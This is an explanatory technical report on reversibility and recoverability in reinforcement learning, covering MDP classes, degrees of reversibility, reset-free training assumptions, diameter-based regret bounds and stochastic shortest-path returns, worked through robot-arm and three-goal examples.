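# Reversibility and recoverability in reinforcement learning: when an agent can safely return to its start state

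## States, goals and resets: what it means for a learning agent to go back

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. It tries an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Reversibility concerns whether the agent can undo what it has done. Recoverability concerns whether it can still get back to a state from which the task can begin again. Both matter because the agent learns partly by making mistakes, and a mistake it cannot recover from ends the learning as well as the attempt. Starting over takes almost no effort in a simulator, but for a physical robot or a software agent acting on live systems, it takes work and is sometimes impossible.

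We can introduce the vocabulary with a robot arm that has to move a cube from a marked area on a table to a tray. The arm can also carry the cube back, but it can't reach the cube if it knocks it off the table. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a nearly identical setup in *Practice Is Not Free*, using a low-cost arm with one learned policy that places a cube in a tray and another that retrieves it. Each policy leaves the cube where the other needs it to start, so the two can alternate until the cube lands out of reach and a person has to put it back.

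### The cube task as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's widely used textbook, defines it by a few parts.

A state is a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next. For the cube, three rough states are enough: in the marked area, in the tray, or on the floor. A finer description would add the angles and speeds of the arm's joints. The Markov requirement is that earlier history adds nothing to a prediction made from the present state and action. If the gripper slips when its motor is hot, the state should include the motor's temperature.

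An action is whatever the agent gets to choose, from the voltage on a single motor up to "place the cube". Suppose the arm can place the cube quickly, place it carefully, or retrieve it. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In this example, a fast placement puts the cube in the tray 95% of the time and on the floor 5% of the time. A careful placement succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the cube where it was. Retrieving always works. Once the cube is on the floor, every action leaves it there. The reward is 1 whenever the cube lands in the tray and 0 at every other step.

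The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards weighted as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a single reward of 1 at the end of a task. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get there and 0.84 if it needs 17. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at each step. With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect plans for about a hundred steps.

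A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy.

With these pieces it is possible to work out what the floor costs. Let the arm place and retrieve the cube over and over, with nobody to help, and let γ = 0.99. Write V for the value of having the cube in the marked area. If the arm is always careful, then with probability 0.8 it earns 1 and has the cube back in the area two steps later, and with probability 0.2 it is still there after one step:

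V = 0.8 (1 + γ²V) + 0.2 γV, which gives V ≈ 44.6.

If the arm is always fast, V = 0.95 (1 + γ²V), or about 13.8. One placement in twenty leaves the cube on the floor for good, so the arm averages 19 successes before that happens. The Q-value of a single fast placement followed only by careful ones is 0.95 (1 + γ² × 44.6), or about 42.5, so even one fast placement is worse than always being careful, which has a value of 44.6.

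That result depends on the discount factor, though. At γ = 0.5, always being fast is worth 1.25 and always being careful is worth 1.14. An agent that looks only a couple of steps ahead gives very little weight to the later rewards it would lose on the floor.

### Episodes and the free reset

Researchers usually divide the agent's experience into episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task. An episode ends in a terminal state, and then, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it, the agent is reset to a standard starting state or to one drawn at random from a fixed set. The next episode begins independently of how the last one ended.

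If each episode of the cube task is a single placement, fast placing is now worth 0.95 and careful placing 0.80, so the agent learns to be fast. The arm, the table and the probabilities are unchanged. But a cube on the floor and a cube still in the marked area now both score zero, and the reset removes the only difference between these failures by providing a cube in the marked area for the next attempt either way.

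The usual notation makes the difference even harder to see. To use one formula for tasks that end and tasks that go on forever, the textbook treats the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields no further reward. The tray and the floor are then both represented as states that the cube can never leave. Such a model omits the fact that the arm can lift the cube out of the tray but not off the floor.

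Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that the standard framework assumes a fresh start state can be drawn at will, and that typical training runs do this thousands or millions of times. In their example of a robot learning to close a door, the usual method requires someone to open it again after every try. They model a reset as occurring with probability ε at each step, so resets are 1/ε steps apart on average. Conventional experiments reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds or minutes of operation. A person might reasonably agree to step in every few hours or days, which would mean 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets.

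Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *CRONOS* that standard training still relies on frequent resets. They think researchers have widely overlooked this because resetting a simulation takes no effort. When they reset their own simulated scenes less often, objects drifted towards the edges and eventually out of the robot's reach. After that, no attempt could succeed, so there was no reward to learn from.

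On real hardware, the loss is time spent waiting. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) argue that manual resets hold up many real tasks more than slow data collection does, because collection stops completely until a person restores the start state. They therefore train a second policy alongside the task policy. This return policy takes the agent from wherever it has stopped back to a start state. In the cube task, it would retrieve the cube from the tray.

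An agent that can go back will not necessarily do so. Eysenbach and colleagues tested agents on a simulated task, swinging a ball on a string into a cup, in which every move is reversible. Without resets or a return policy, the agent caught the ball once and then kept it in the cup, which earned the maximum reward. It never got the practice it needed to catch a ball that starts below the cup.

The designer also has to choose whether to model the person who does the resetting as part of the environment. In the textbook's example, a can-collecting robot's battery may run flat, after which someone rescues and recharges it. The model treats the rescue as an ordinary transition from low charge to high, with a reward of −3. Treating the cube task the same way would change the floor from a trap (a state the agent can never leave) into a state it can leave with a penalty. This is legitimate, but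 it makes a robot that needs constant rescue look like one that copes alone. It is clearer to leave the rescuer out of the transition probabilities, which makes the floor a trap, and to count manual resets separately.

### Four questions about going back

"Can the agent go back?" can mean at least four things: whether it can undo a particular action, whether it can reach a start state from its current state, how much effort getting there would take, and whether its current state is harmful. The answers often agree, which is probably why people confuse the questions, but no answer determines any of the others. A few incidents at the table show how they can differ.

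| What the arm does | Can it undo the action? | Can it still reach a start state? | What going back takes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches the cube while gripping it | No | Yes | One ordinary movement | None |
| Turns left, with the cube already on the floor | Yes, by turning right | No | A person to fetch the cube | None |
| Pushes the cube to the far edge of the table | Yes | Yes | A hundred small nudges | None |
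| Swings out at head height over a gangway | Yes | Yes | One movement | Danger to anyone passing |
| Knocks the cube onto a carpet | No | No | A person, for five seconds | None |

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) defines an action as reversible if some later course of action returns the agent to the original state with certainty. Probabilities between 0 and 1 give degrees of reversibility. If a robot arm scratches a cube while gripping it, the grip is irreversible by this definition, because nothing the arm does can remove the scratch. The task can still restart at once if it only requires a cube somewhere inside a marked area.

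Whether an action is reversible therefore largely depends on what the state description includes. If it records only which of three regions the cube is in, the model omits the scratch and gripping becomes reversible. Almost nothing the arm does is reversible if the description records the cube's position to the micrometre. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, encountered this problem with a simulated agent that has to push a box out of its way. The agent can push the box back, but it ends up on the other side of the box and so cannot restore the exact earlier state. A penalty based on whether the agent could return to that exact state was at its maximum for any push, whether into the open or into a corner from which the box could never be removed.

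Some measures also combine whether an agent can return with how long returning takes. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of one state from another as the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps taken to get there. With γ = 1, this is the probability of ever arriving. With γ below 1, taking longer also lowers the score. At γ = 0.99, a certain return that takes 100 steps scores 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of returning immediately. An engineer deciding whether to leave a robot alone overnight can't distinguish these two cases from the score alone.

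Irreversibility is most often used as a proxy for harm, but it is a poor one because it can be both too strict and too coarse. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that breaks a vase by taking a short cut with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but the first agent could have walked round the vase, while the second has no other way to do its job. A strict rule against making the start state unreachable would forbid the omelette however large the reward. Under the same rule, breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred. Grinsztajn and colleagues add that an irreversible step is sometimes welcome because it can permanently remove a risk.

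Eysenbach and colleagues start from the intuition that reversible sequences of actions are safe, because the agent can always undo them. But if the arm over the gangway hits a person, swinging it back restores the arm's position without undoing the injury. If the state description leaves people out, as the three-state model of the cube does, the model will still class the swing as reversible after the injury.

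*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses "irrecoverable" for a state that is not yet a safety violation but from which every sequence of actions leads to one. By that definition, a cube sliding off the edge above a glass screen is irrecoverable before anything has broken, but a cube lying on the carpet where the arm can never retrieve it is not, provided nothing bad follows. From here on, "recoverable" instead describes a state from which some policy reaches a start state with a stated probability, whether or not the state is harmful.

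### The other "reversible"

"Reversible Markov decision process" (MDP) has two meanings. From here on, this report follows Sharma and colleagues, who call an MDP reversible when the agent can get from any state to any other. Many authors call such an MDP ergodic, and others call it communicating.

In probability theory, a random process is reversible if it looks the same when run backwards. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) gives the usual test, the detailed balance equations: πᵢpᵢⱼ = πⱼpⱼᵢ for every pair of states, where πᵢ is the long-run share of time in state i and pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from i to j. This means that moves from i to j are as frequent as moves from j to i. Anantharam, in *Reversible Markov decision processes and the Gaussian free field*, calls a decision process reversible if it meets this condition under every fixed policy. A process can keep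 returning to a state without being reversible in this sense. The second hand of a clock, an example from *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), returns to twelve every minute but is not reversible because it never ticks backwards.

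## Formal conditions for returning to a start state

Whether an agent can get back to a start state depends on which states lead to which. We can draw any finite MDP as a graph, with a dot for each state and an arrow from one state to another wherever some action can take the agent between them. The arrows show which moves are possible, but not how likely they are.

### Communicating, weakly communicating and multichain MDPs

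In a communicating MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other, the policy it needs may differ from one pair of states to the next. The cube task would be communicating if the arm could never knock the cube off the table:

marked area ⇄ tray

In *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, Boone and Zhang (2024) use a finite diameter as an equivalent test. The diameter is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest.

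The states of a weakly communicating MDP fall into two groups, according to the definition in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024). One group is closed, which means the agent can't leave it, and within it the agent can get from any state to any other. The states in the other group, which may be empty, are transient under every policy: whatever the agent does, it eventually leaves them for good. Suppose the cube arrives in a sealed box, and the arm's only possible first move is to open it:

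sealed box → marked area ⇄ tray

Multichain is the most general class. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, treat it as containing all the others. From here on, "multichain" refers only to MDPs that are not even weakly communicating. The original cube task is one of them:

tray ⇄ marked area → floor

The cube cannot leave the floor once it lands there, but the arm can keep it off the floor forever by never placing it fast, so the marked area and the tray are not transient under every policy. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes how to split such an MDP into communicating parts, each with its own permitted actions, plus any transient states. In this example, the floor is one part, and the marked area and the tray form another in which fast placement is not permitted.

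A weakly communicating MDP does not guarantee that the agent can return to its start state. The arm, for example, never gets its sealed box back. The situation is worse if we remove careful placing, so that the arm can only place fast and retrieve. Every policy then ends with the cube on the floor. This MDP is weakly communicating because the floor by itself is the closed group and the other two states are transient under every policy. Theorists find the class useful because the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. In this example, it is zero.

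Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the agent starts inside the communicating group of states. For multichain MDPs, they assume that the agent can return to the start state from every state it can reach from the start. This second assumption allows any number of traps elsewhere in the MDP, as long as no policy leads from the start into one.

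It also allows the state space to include states that can never be reached. Fruit and colleagues give the example of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The usual state space includes rightward speeds at the far left edge, although the car can only be at that edge if it is stationary or moving left. No policy reaches those states, so the MDP is not communicating, but this doesn't affect the car's ability to return.

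Fruit and colleagues add that their starting assumption holds in any domain with resets, including Mountain Car and Atari games. In those domains, returning to the start may depend on the reset. A proof that relies on the assumption could therefore apply to the benchmark but not to the same task on a robot that nobody resets.

A second way of classifying MDPs causes some confusion because it uses the same words. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, in which the agent has no choices left. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes an MDP as unichain if every policy produces a chain with only one closed set of states that the agent keeps revisiting, and as multichain otherwise. A communicating MDP can be multichain. Yu and colleagues give an example with two states, where the agent can either stay in its current state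 or move to the other. The agent can always go back, but the policy of always staying creates two closed sets.

*Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) points out that the communicating condition concerns some policy, while the unichain condition concerns every policy. A deterministic MDP is not unichain if its graph contains two loops with no state in common. Adding a route in each direction between two separate unichain MDPs lets the agent move back and forth between them, but the combined MDP is generally not unichain.

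### Three meanings of "ergodic"

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use "ergodic" to mean communicating, or informally, that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Sharma and colleagues took their definition of a reversible MDP from this paper. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* instead defines an ergodic MDP as one in which a single policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The two definitions are equivalent for finite MDPs.

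"Ergodic" has a stricter meaning for Markov chains. A chain is ergodic if it is irreducible, meaning it can eventually get from any state to any other, and aperiodic, meaning its returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some number of steps greater than one. Yu and colleagues call an MDP ergodic only if every stationary policy (one whose choices depend only on the current state) produces an ergodic chain. Few robots would meet this condition. If the arm has a "wait" action that changes nothing, the policy of always waiting never leaves its first state, so the MDP is not ergodic in this sense even if the arm can undo everything it does.

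The third meaning concerns rewards. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average over infinitely many runs at a single moment. In their example of a non-ergodic process, a gambler stakes everything on a fair coin each round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth across all such gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a gambler's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost every gambler ends up with close to nothing.

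Traps can cause the same kind of gap. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. On the first trip, the direct route averages about 89 points and the safe route earns 80. However, a robot that always takes the direct route averages 99 deliveries before someone destroys it, for a total of about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

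Rewards can be ergodic even when the agent cannot recover. Baumann and colleagues define a weaker, asymptotic version of ergodicity, which only requires the two averages to agree in the long run. They prove that it holds whenever the chain is aperiodic and has one closed set of recurring states. The robot that always goes direct satisfies this, because its only lasting state is destruction and both averages settle at zero.

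An agent's ability to return to its start state also doesn't guarantee that its rewards are ergodic. In one version of the two-state example, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in one state and 0 in the other. A coin toss determines its starting state, and it always stays there. Each run averages either 0 or 1, while the average over all runs is 0.5. The rewards are therefore not ergodic, even though the agent could have switched states at any time.

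### How reversible an action is

The classes above describe a whole MDP. To compare individual actions, Grinsztajn and colleagues define the degree of reversibility of taking action a in state s:

φ_K(s, a) = the highest probability, over all policies, of being in s again within K steps of taking a there.

The K steps include the action itself. Without the time limit, the quantity is φ(s, a), the highest probability of ever returning to s. A reversible action therefore has φ = 1, and Grinsztajn and colleagues call an action irreversible only if φ = 0.

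In the cube task, a careful placement leaves the cube where it was 20% of the time, and otherwise the arm can retrieve it on the next step. So φ₁ = 0.2 and φ₂ = 1, and the action is reversible. A fast placement has φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 0.95. In the remaining 5% of cases the cube is on the floor, where the arm cannot retrieve it even with more time, so φ is also 0.95. By this definition, fast placing is neither reversible nor irreversible.

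The choice of K can change whether an action counts as reversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues use Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, as a test. In one position, undoing a single push against a wall takes at least 17 moves because the player has to take the box on a detour, so φ₁₀ = 0 and φ = 1 for that push.

Grinsztajn and colleagues considered two other definitions. One discounted later returns, which made its value depend on the discount factor. The other used the highest probability of being back at any single step, which penalises a return whose timing varies. The definition they chose separates the probability of returning from the time it takes, so an engineer has to specify the acceptable time through K.

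φ also describes the best possible policy, which may not be the one the agent has. Grinsztajn and colleagues define a version for a fixed policy and prove a lower bound on it. If the policy takes every action with probability at least ρ in every state, its chance of returning within K steps is at least ρᴷ times φ_K. For an agent choosing at random among four moves, with K = 17, that guarantees only about one chance in 17 billion. The true chance may be higher, but an action that is reversible on paper can still strand an agent that has not learned the way back.

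The probability attached to a recoverable state is the highest probability with which any policy can reach a start state from it. Reversibility also uses the highest probability any policy can achieve, but the target is the state in which the agent acted. A return policy learns something close to the probability for recoverable states. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that if the return policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, its Q-value for an action is the probability that the return will succeed.

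### When a possible return is a certain one

Moldovan and Abbeel define an ergodic MDP as one where the agent reaches each state with probability 1, while Sharma and colleagues only require a probability above zero. The two requirements are equivalent in a finite communicating MDP.

In an MDP with n states, there is a route from any state to the start of at most n − 1 steps, since a shortest route never visits a state twice. The agent has a positive probability of completing each route without leaving it. Let p be the smallest of these probabilities. The agent follows the route from its current state, and if a transition takes it off that route, it follows the route from its new state instead. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least p, so the probability that k attempts all fail is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

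A gripper that retrieves the cube from the tray on 1% of attempts, and otherwise leaves it there, has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a better than 99% chance within 500. The agent doesn't need to know the routes between states. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that in a communicating MDP, choosing actions uniformly at random will take the agent from any state to any other in a finite expected time.

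The argument requires a finite number of states. Suppose a robot on an endless line moves one metre further from home with probability 0.6 and one metre closer with probability 0.4. It can always get home, but from one metre away its chance of ever doing so is only two in three. Each step outward makes the journey home longer and less likely, so the probability of return has no positive lower bound across all states.

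It also needs every failure to leave the agent in a state from which it can try again. Suppose a different gripper retrieves the cube with probability 0.8 on each attempt. If a failed attempt leaves the cube in the tray, the chance of success is 96% within two attempts and 99.97% within five. If a failed attempt knocks the cube onto the floor, the chance stays at 80% however long the arm has. An agent that practises the task faces this risk each time, so the chance of ten successful retrievals in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

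Some papers replace the probability with a yes-or-no label. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) calls a state reversible if it belongs to the same component of the MDP as the start states. A component is a set of states in which each state can be reached from every other with non-zero probability under some policy. The tray therefore counts as reversible even though one retrieval in five loses the cube, and it would still count if 99 in 100 did. If every action has a certain outcome, the label loses no information, because the probability of return is always 0 or 1.

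The coarse yes-or-no label makes it easier to find when the agent got stuck. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so Xie and colleagues can find that moment by binary search, asking a person about roughly log T of the T states the agent visited. Binary search would be unreliable with a label such as "recoverable with probability at least 0.9", because an agent can pass through a state with a 0.8 chance of return and still reach the start. The yes-or-no label is good for finding out whether the agent is already stuck, but much less useful for deciding whether a risk is worth taking.

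Attaching a probability to a state also has limits. Moldovan and Abbeel construct an MDP in which two policies take the same first action from the same state, but one has a 0.8 chance of returning home and the other is certain to end in a trap. They conclude that safety is a property of policies and cannot be determined by listing safe states.

### Three assumptions about goals

An agent that practises a task has to return to its start state from wherever the task takes it, so the most important state to be able to return from is often the goal. Researchers who study learning without resets make at least three assumptions about returning from the goal.

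Under Sharma and colleagues' condition that the whole MDP is communicating, the agent can explore freely because no action can leave it permanently stuck. They note that any policy with a non-zero probability of taking every action will eventually visit every state. In their door-closing example, an agent acting at random would eventually reopen the door, though they add that this can be very inefficient.

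The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can push an object out of its own reach. For such cases, Sharma and colleagues give the agent an action that requests an intervention and add a budget to the state. Each request uses an amount of the budget that depends on the state and the kind of help. Training ends when the budget runs out.

Xie and colleagues allow traps, assuming only that the states visited by the optimal policy are in the same component as the start states. The agent can therefore avoid traps without giving up the best behaviour, and it can practise that behaviour many times. While learning, it may still fall into a trap and need a person to reset it, but these resets should become rarer as it improves. Without the assumption, they point out, someone would have to reset the environment after every successful attempt. Manual resets would then become more frequent as the agent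 got better at the task.

Eysenbach and colleagues assume that some policy can return to a start state from at least one reachable state of maximum reward. The others can all be traps. In one of their small grid experiments, two goals have equal rewards, but the agent can leave only one of them. The task reward doesn't favor either goal, but the return policy steers the agent away from the one it could not leave. If the agent cannot return from any state of maximum reward, it must either accept a lower reward or be reset manually each time it earns the maximum.

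These conditions run from strongest to weakest in tasks where the optimal policy ends in a state of maximum reward. A communicating MDP has only one component, so the optimal policy can't leave it. If the optimal policy reaches a maximum-reward state without leaving the start state's component, the agent can return to the start from at least one such state.

### A start state with three goals

The assumptions can be tested on a small MDP with a start state S and three goals, A, B and C. From S, the agent can reach any goal it chooses in one step, and it receives a reward only when it reaches a goal.

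- From A, it can return to S in one step with certainty.
- From B, the way back takes ten steps. It ends at S with probability 0.8 and in a pit with probability 0.2.
- From C, there is no way back. C and the pit are both traps.

Going to A has φ = 1, going to B has φ = 0.8, and going to C has φ = 0. For going to B, φ_K is zero for any K below 11. S, A, B and the path back from B are all in one component, so Xie and colleagues' label is the same for A and B.

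Suppose every goal gives a reward of 1. The MDP is not communicating, because of C and the pit. If we judge the agent on a single attempt from S, going to any of the three goals is optimal. Xie and colleagues' assumption holds if "the optimal policy" goes to A or B, but fails if it goes to C. Eysenbach and colleagues' assumption holds whichever optimal policy is meant, because A gives the maximum reward and the agent can return from it to S with certainty.

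Judging the agent on all its future rewards breaks the tie. With γ = 0.99, going to A repeatedly gives a return of 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50. Going to B repeatedly gives 1/(1 − 0.8γ¹¹), or about 3.5, and going to C gives 1. The optimal policy now visits only S and A, so both of the weaker assumptions hold.

If the reward in C is 10 and the others stay at 1, C is the best choice on a single attempt. The optimal policy then leaves the start state's component, and the agent cannot return from the only state with maximum reward, so all three assumptions fail. Every successful practice run requires a manual reset. A return policy that blocked irreversible moves would avoid those resets by keeping the agent out of C, but the agent would get only a tenth of the available reward.

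But if we count all future rewards at γ = 0.99, going to A repeatedly is worth about 50, and C is worth only 10. The optimal policy keeps moving between S and A, which satisfies Xie and colleagues' assumption. Eysenbach and colleagues' assumption, supposedly the weaker one, rules this task out because C is still the only state of maximum reward. At γ = 0.9, going to A repeatedly is worth only about 5.3, so C becomes optimal again and both assumptions fail.

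| Assumption | All goals pay 1, one attempt | C pays 10, one attempt | C pays 10, all future rewards, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole MDP is communicating | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The optimal policy stays in the start's component | Holds if it goes to A or B | Fails | Holds |
| Some state of maximum reward has a way back | Holds | Fails | Fails |

Whether to judge an agent on one attempt or on all its future rewards depends on what the agent is for. Sharma and colleagues distinguish a deployment setting, in which the agent trains without resets and is then tested from a start state, from a continuing setting, in which it is scored on its average reward over its whole life. For deployment, the designer wants a policy that goes to C, even though it is hard to practise. In the continuing setting, going to A repeatedly gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, while a single reward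 at C, however large, averages out to zero over an endless life.

B shows why an assumption about returning should state a probability. If B is the only goal, the agent following the optimal policy stays in the start's component until it falls into the pit by chance, and some policy can return from B at least 80% of the time. If the two weaker assumptions only require that returning is possible, this task satisfies both and counts as one the agent can practise by itself, even though it would reach B an average of five times before someone had to lift it out of the pit.

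## The cost of returning, and when a reset is cheaper

An agent may be able to return to its start state but take too long for the return to be practical. In a finite communicating MDP, the agent can return from any state with probability 1, but this may take three steps on average or three million. We can illustrate the difference by changing the numbers in the earlier example with start state S and three goals. Each goal is now two steps from S.

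- A pays 1, and the way back takes three steps.
- B pays 1.5. At each step there, the agent has a 0.01 chance of getting back to S and otherwise stays where it is.
- C pays 3 and has no way back. A person has to reset the agent, which takes as long as 200 steps.

An event with a 1-in-100 chance of happening at each step takes 100 steps on average to happen. Over a long run, the average reward per step is the average reward for one round trip divided by the trip's average length.

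| Goal | Average round trip | Reward per step | Reward per step if a reset takes 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 steps | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 102 steps | 0.0147 | 0.0147 |
| C | 202 steps | 0.0149 | 0.0577 |

A gives the least reward per visit but over 13 times as much per step as B or C. B and C give almost the same reward per step, although the agent is certain to return from B and C is a trap. With a 50-step reset, C gives nearly four times as much reward per step as B. C gives more than B whenever the reset takes fewer than 202 steps, but more than A only if it takes fewer than 13.

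If the agent can also request a reset at B, it should do so whenever the reset takes less than 100 steps. It should ask on arrival or not at all, because its chance of returning is the same at every step. An agent that doesn't know that probability has a reason to wait before asking, since a long wait is evidence that B is a trap.

### Expected return time and diameter

The expected return time of a state is the average number of steps that the fastest policy takes from there to a start state. It is 3 at A, 100 at B and infinite at C unless someone helps. The diameter applies the same idea to every pair of states. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

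D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[T(s′ | π, s)],

where T(s′ | π, s) is the step at which policy π, starting from s, first reaches s′. Without C, the diameter of the example is a little over 100, and the wait at B accounts for nearly all of it. If we include C and count its reset as a 200-step way back, the diameter is a little over 200.

The diameter matters because a learner has to try actions before it knows which ones are bad. Each mistake can take it to a state from which it needs up to D steps to get back to a good one. Jaksch and colleagues measure the total loss as regret, which is the best possible average reward times the number of steps T, minus the reward the learner collects.

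Their algorithm, UCRL2, counts the transitions and rewards it observes and works out which MDPs are statistically plausible given those counts. It picks the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for it. Once the agent has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, the algorithm repeats the calculation. Nobody resets the agent at any point. For an MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

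34 · D · S · √(A T log(T/δ)).

The total loss grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. However, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given loss per step grows with D², where D is the length of the longest journey, so making that journey ten times longer requires about a hundred times as much experience.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid some dependence on the diameter. For every algorithm, there is an MDP on which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided there are at least ten states and ten actions and D and T are large enough. With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 100, this lower bound is 1,500 after a million steps. With the same values and δ = 0.05, the upper bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 340 billion steps. These bounds are useful for predicting how difficulty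 grows with the length of the way back, but not for deciding how long to run a robot.

### When the diameter overstates the difficulty

The two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS), and theorists spent more than a decade closing the gap. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) reports an algorithm for communicating MDPs whose regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

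Other work replaced the diameter with something smaller. The diameter depends on the slowest journey between any two states in the MDP, even if a good agent would never need to make it. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) instead uses the reward an agent loses by starting in one state rather than another. An optimal agent that starts at B earns nothing for 100 steps on average, while one that starts at S earns 0.2 per step by going to A, so the agent that starts at B loses 20 in reward. The bias function assigns each state a number so that the difference between two states' numbers is this long-run advantage. Its span, written sp(h*), is the largest such difference. Here the span is about 20, or about 13 after scaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

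Bartlett and Tewari prove that the difference in bias between two states is at most the best average reward times the travel time from the worse state to the better one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is therefore at most the diameter, and it can be far smaller. In their example, one state gives a reward of 1 − α per step and another gives 1. Each attempt to move from the first to the second succeeds with probability ε, but the agent can never go back, so the diameter is infinite. The span is α/ε, which is 10 if α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

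A small span doesn't guarantee that an agent can return to its start state. An agent that only needs reward loses nothing if it can't leave the better state, but a robot that has to practise a task needs to return to the start.

Boone and Zhang compare the main algorithms, including their own, PMEVI-DT:

| Algorithm | Regret grows as | Must know a bound on the span | Practical to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
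| UCRL2 | D S √(AT) | No | Yes |
| REGAL | sp(h*) S √(AT) | Yes | No |
| SCAL | sp(h*) S √(AT) | Yes | Yes |
| EBF | √(sp(h*) S A T) | Yes | No |
| PMEVI-DT | √(sp(h*) S A T) | No | Yes |

The last two match the best known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. PMEVI-DT's guarantee applies only when T is at least the fifth power of the span, which is 3.2 million steps for a span of 20.

Bartlett and Tewari also stated a much higher lower bound, proportional to the expected time to reach the state with the highest bias from the worst starting state. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) pointed out that the proof fails and that the result should count as a conjecture. PMEVI-DT's later upper bound grows only with the square root of the span, which rules out the conjectured bound when travel times are long.

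A learner can also mistake a state that is slow to leave for one it can never leave. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) gives an example in which one state lies outside the communicating part of the MDP, and every action there has a small probability p of reaching the rest. If there are four actions, the learner tries each 1,000 times and p is 1 in 8,000, it has a 61% chance of never observing an exit. If it observes none, it will estimate the state's long-run reward as if it had to stay there forever, and the error can be large.

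### The way back as a shortest-path problem

An agent that only has to return to its task's start state faces a stochastic shortest path problem, which means reaching one target at the lowest expected total cost when actions have uncertain outcomes. It doesn't need to travel between every pair of states.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, give every action in every state a cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1. They call a policy proper if it reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, and they assume that at least one proper policy exists. With positive costs, the lowest expected cost J(s) of getting to the target from s satisfies

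J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′)],

where J is zero at the target. If every step costs 1, J is the expected return time. At B, J = 1 + 0.99 J, so J = 100.

Costs can represent energy or wear instead of time, and then the lowest-cost way back may not be the fastest. Suppose a robot arm can carry an object home in three steps that cost 1 each, or drag it there in 100 steps that cost 0.01 each. Dragging has a lower total cost, 1 instead of 3, but takes 97 more steps.

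Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2021) note in *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path* that if some steps cost nothing, an agent that minimises its immediate costs can get stuck in a loop of them and never return. The usual remedy is to add a small cost to every step, which makes the total cost infinite for any policy that might never return.

In this setting, regret is the extra cost that the learner pays over K returns, compared with the best proper policy. It is infinite if even one return never finishes. The 2021 paper proves a bound that grows as

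√((J_max² + J_max) S A K),

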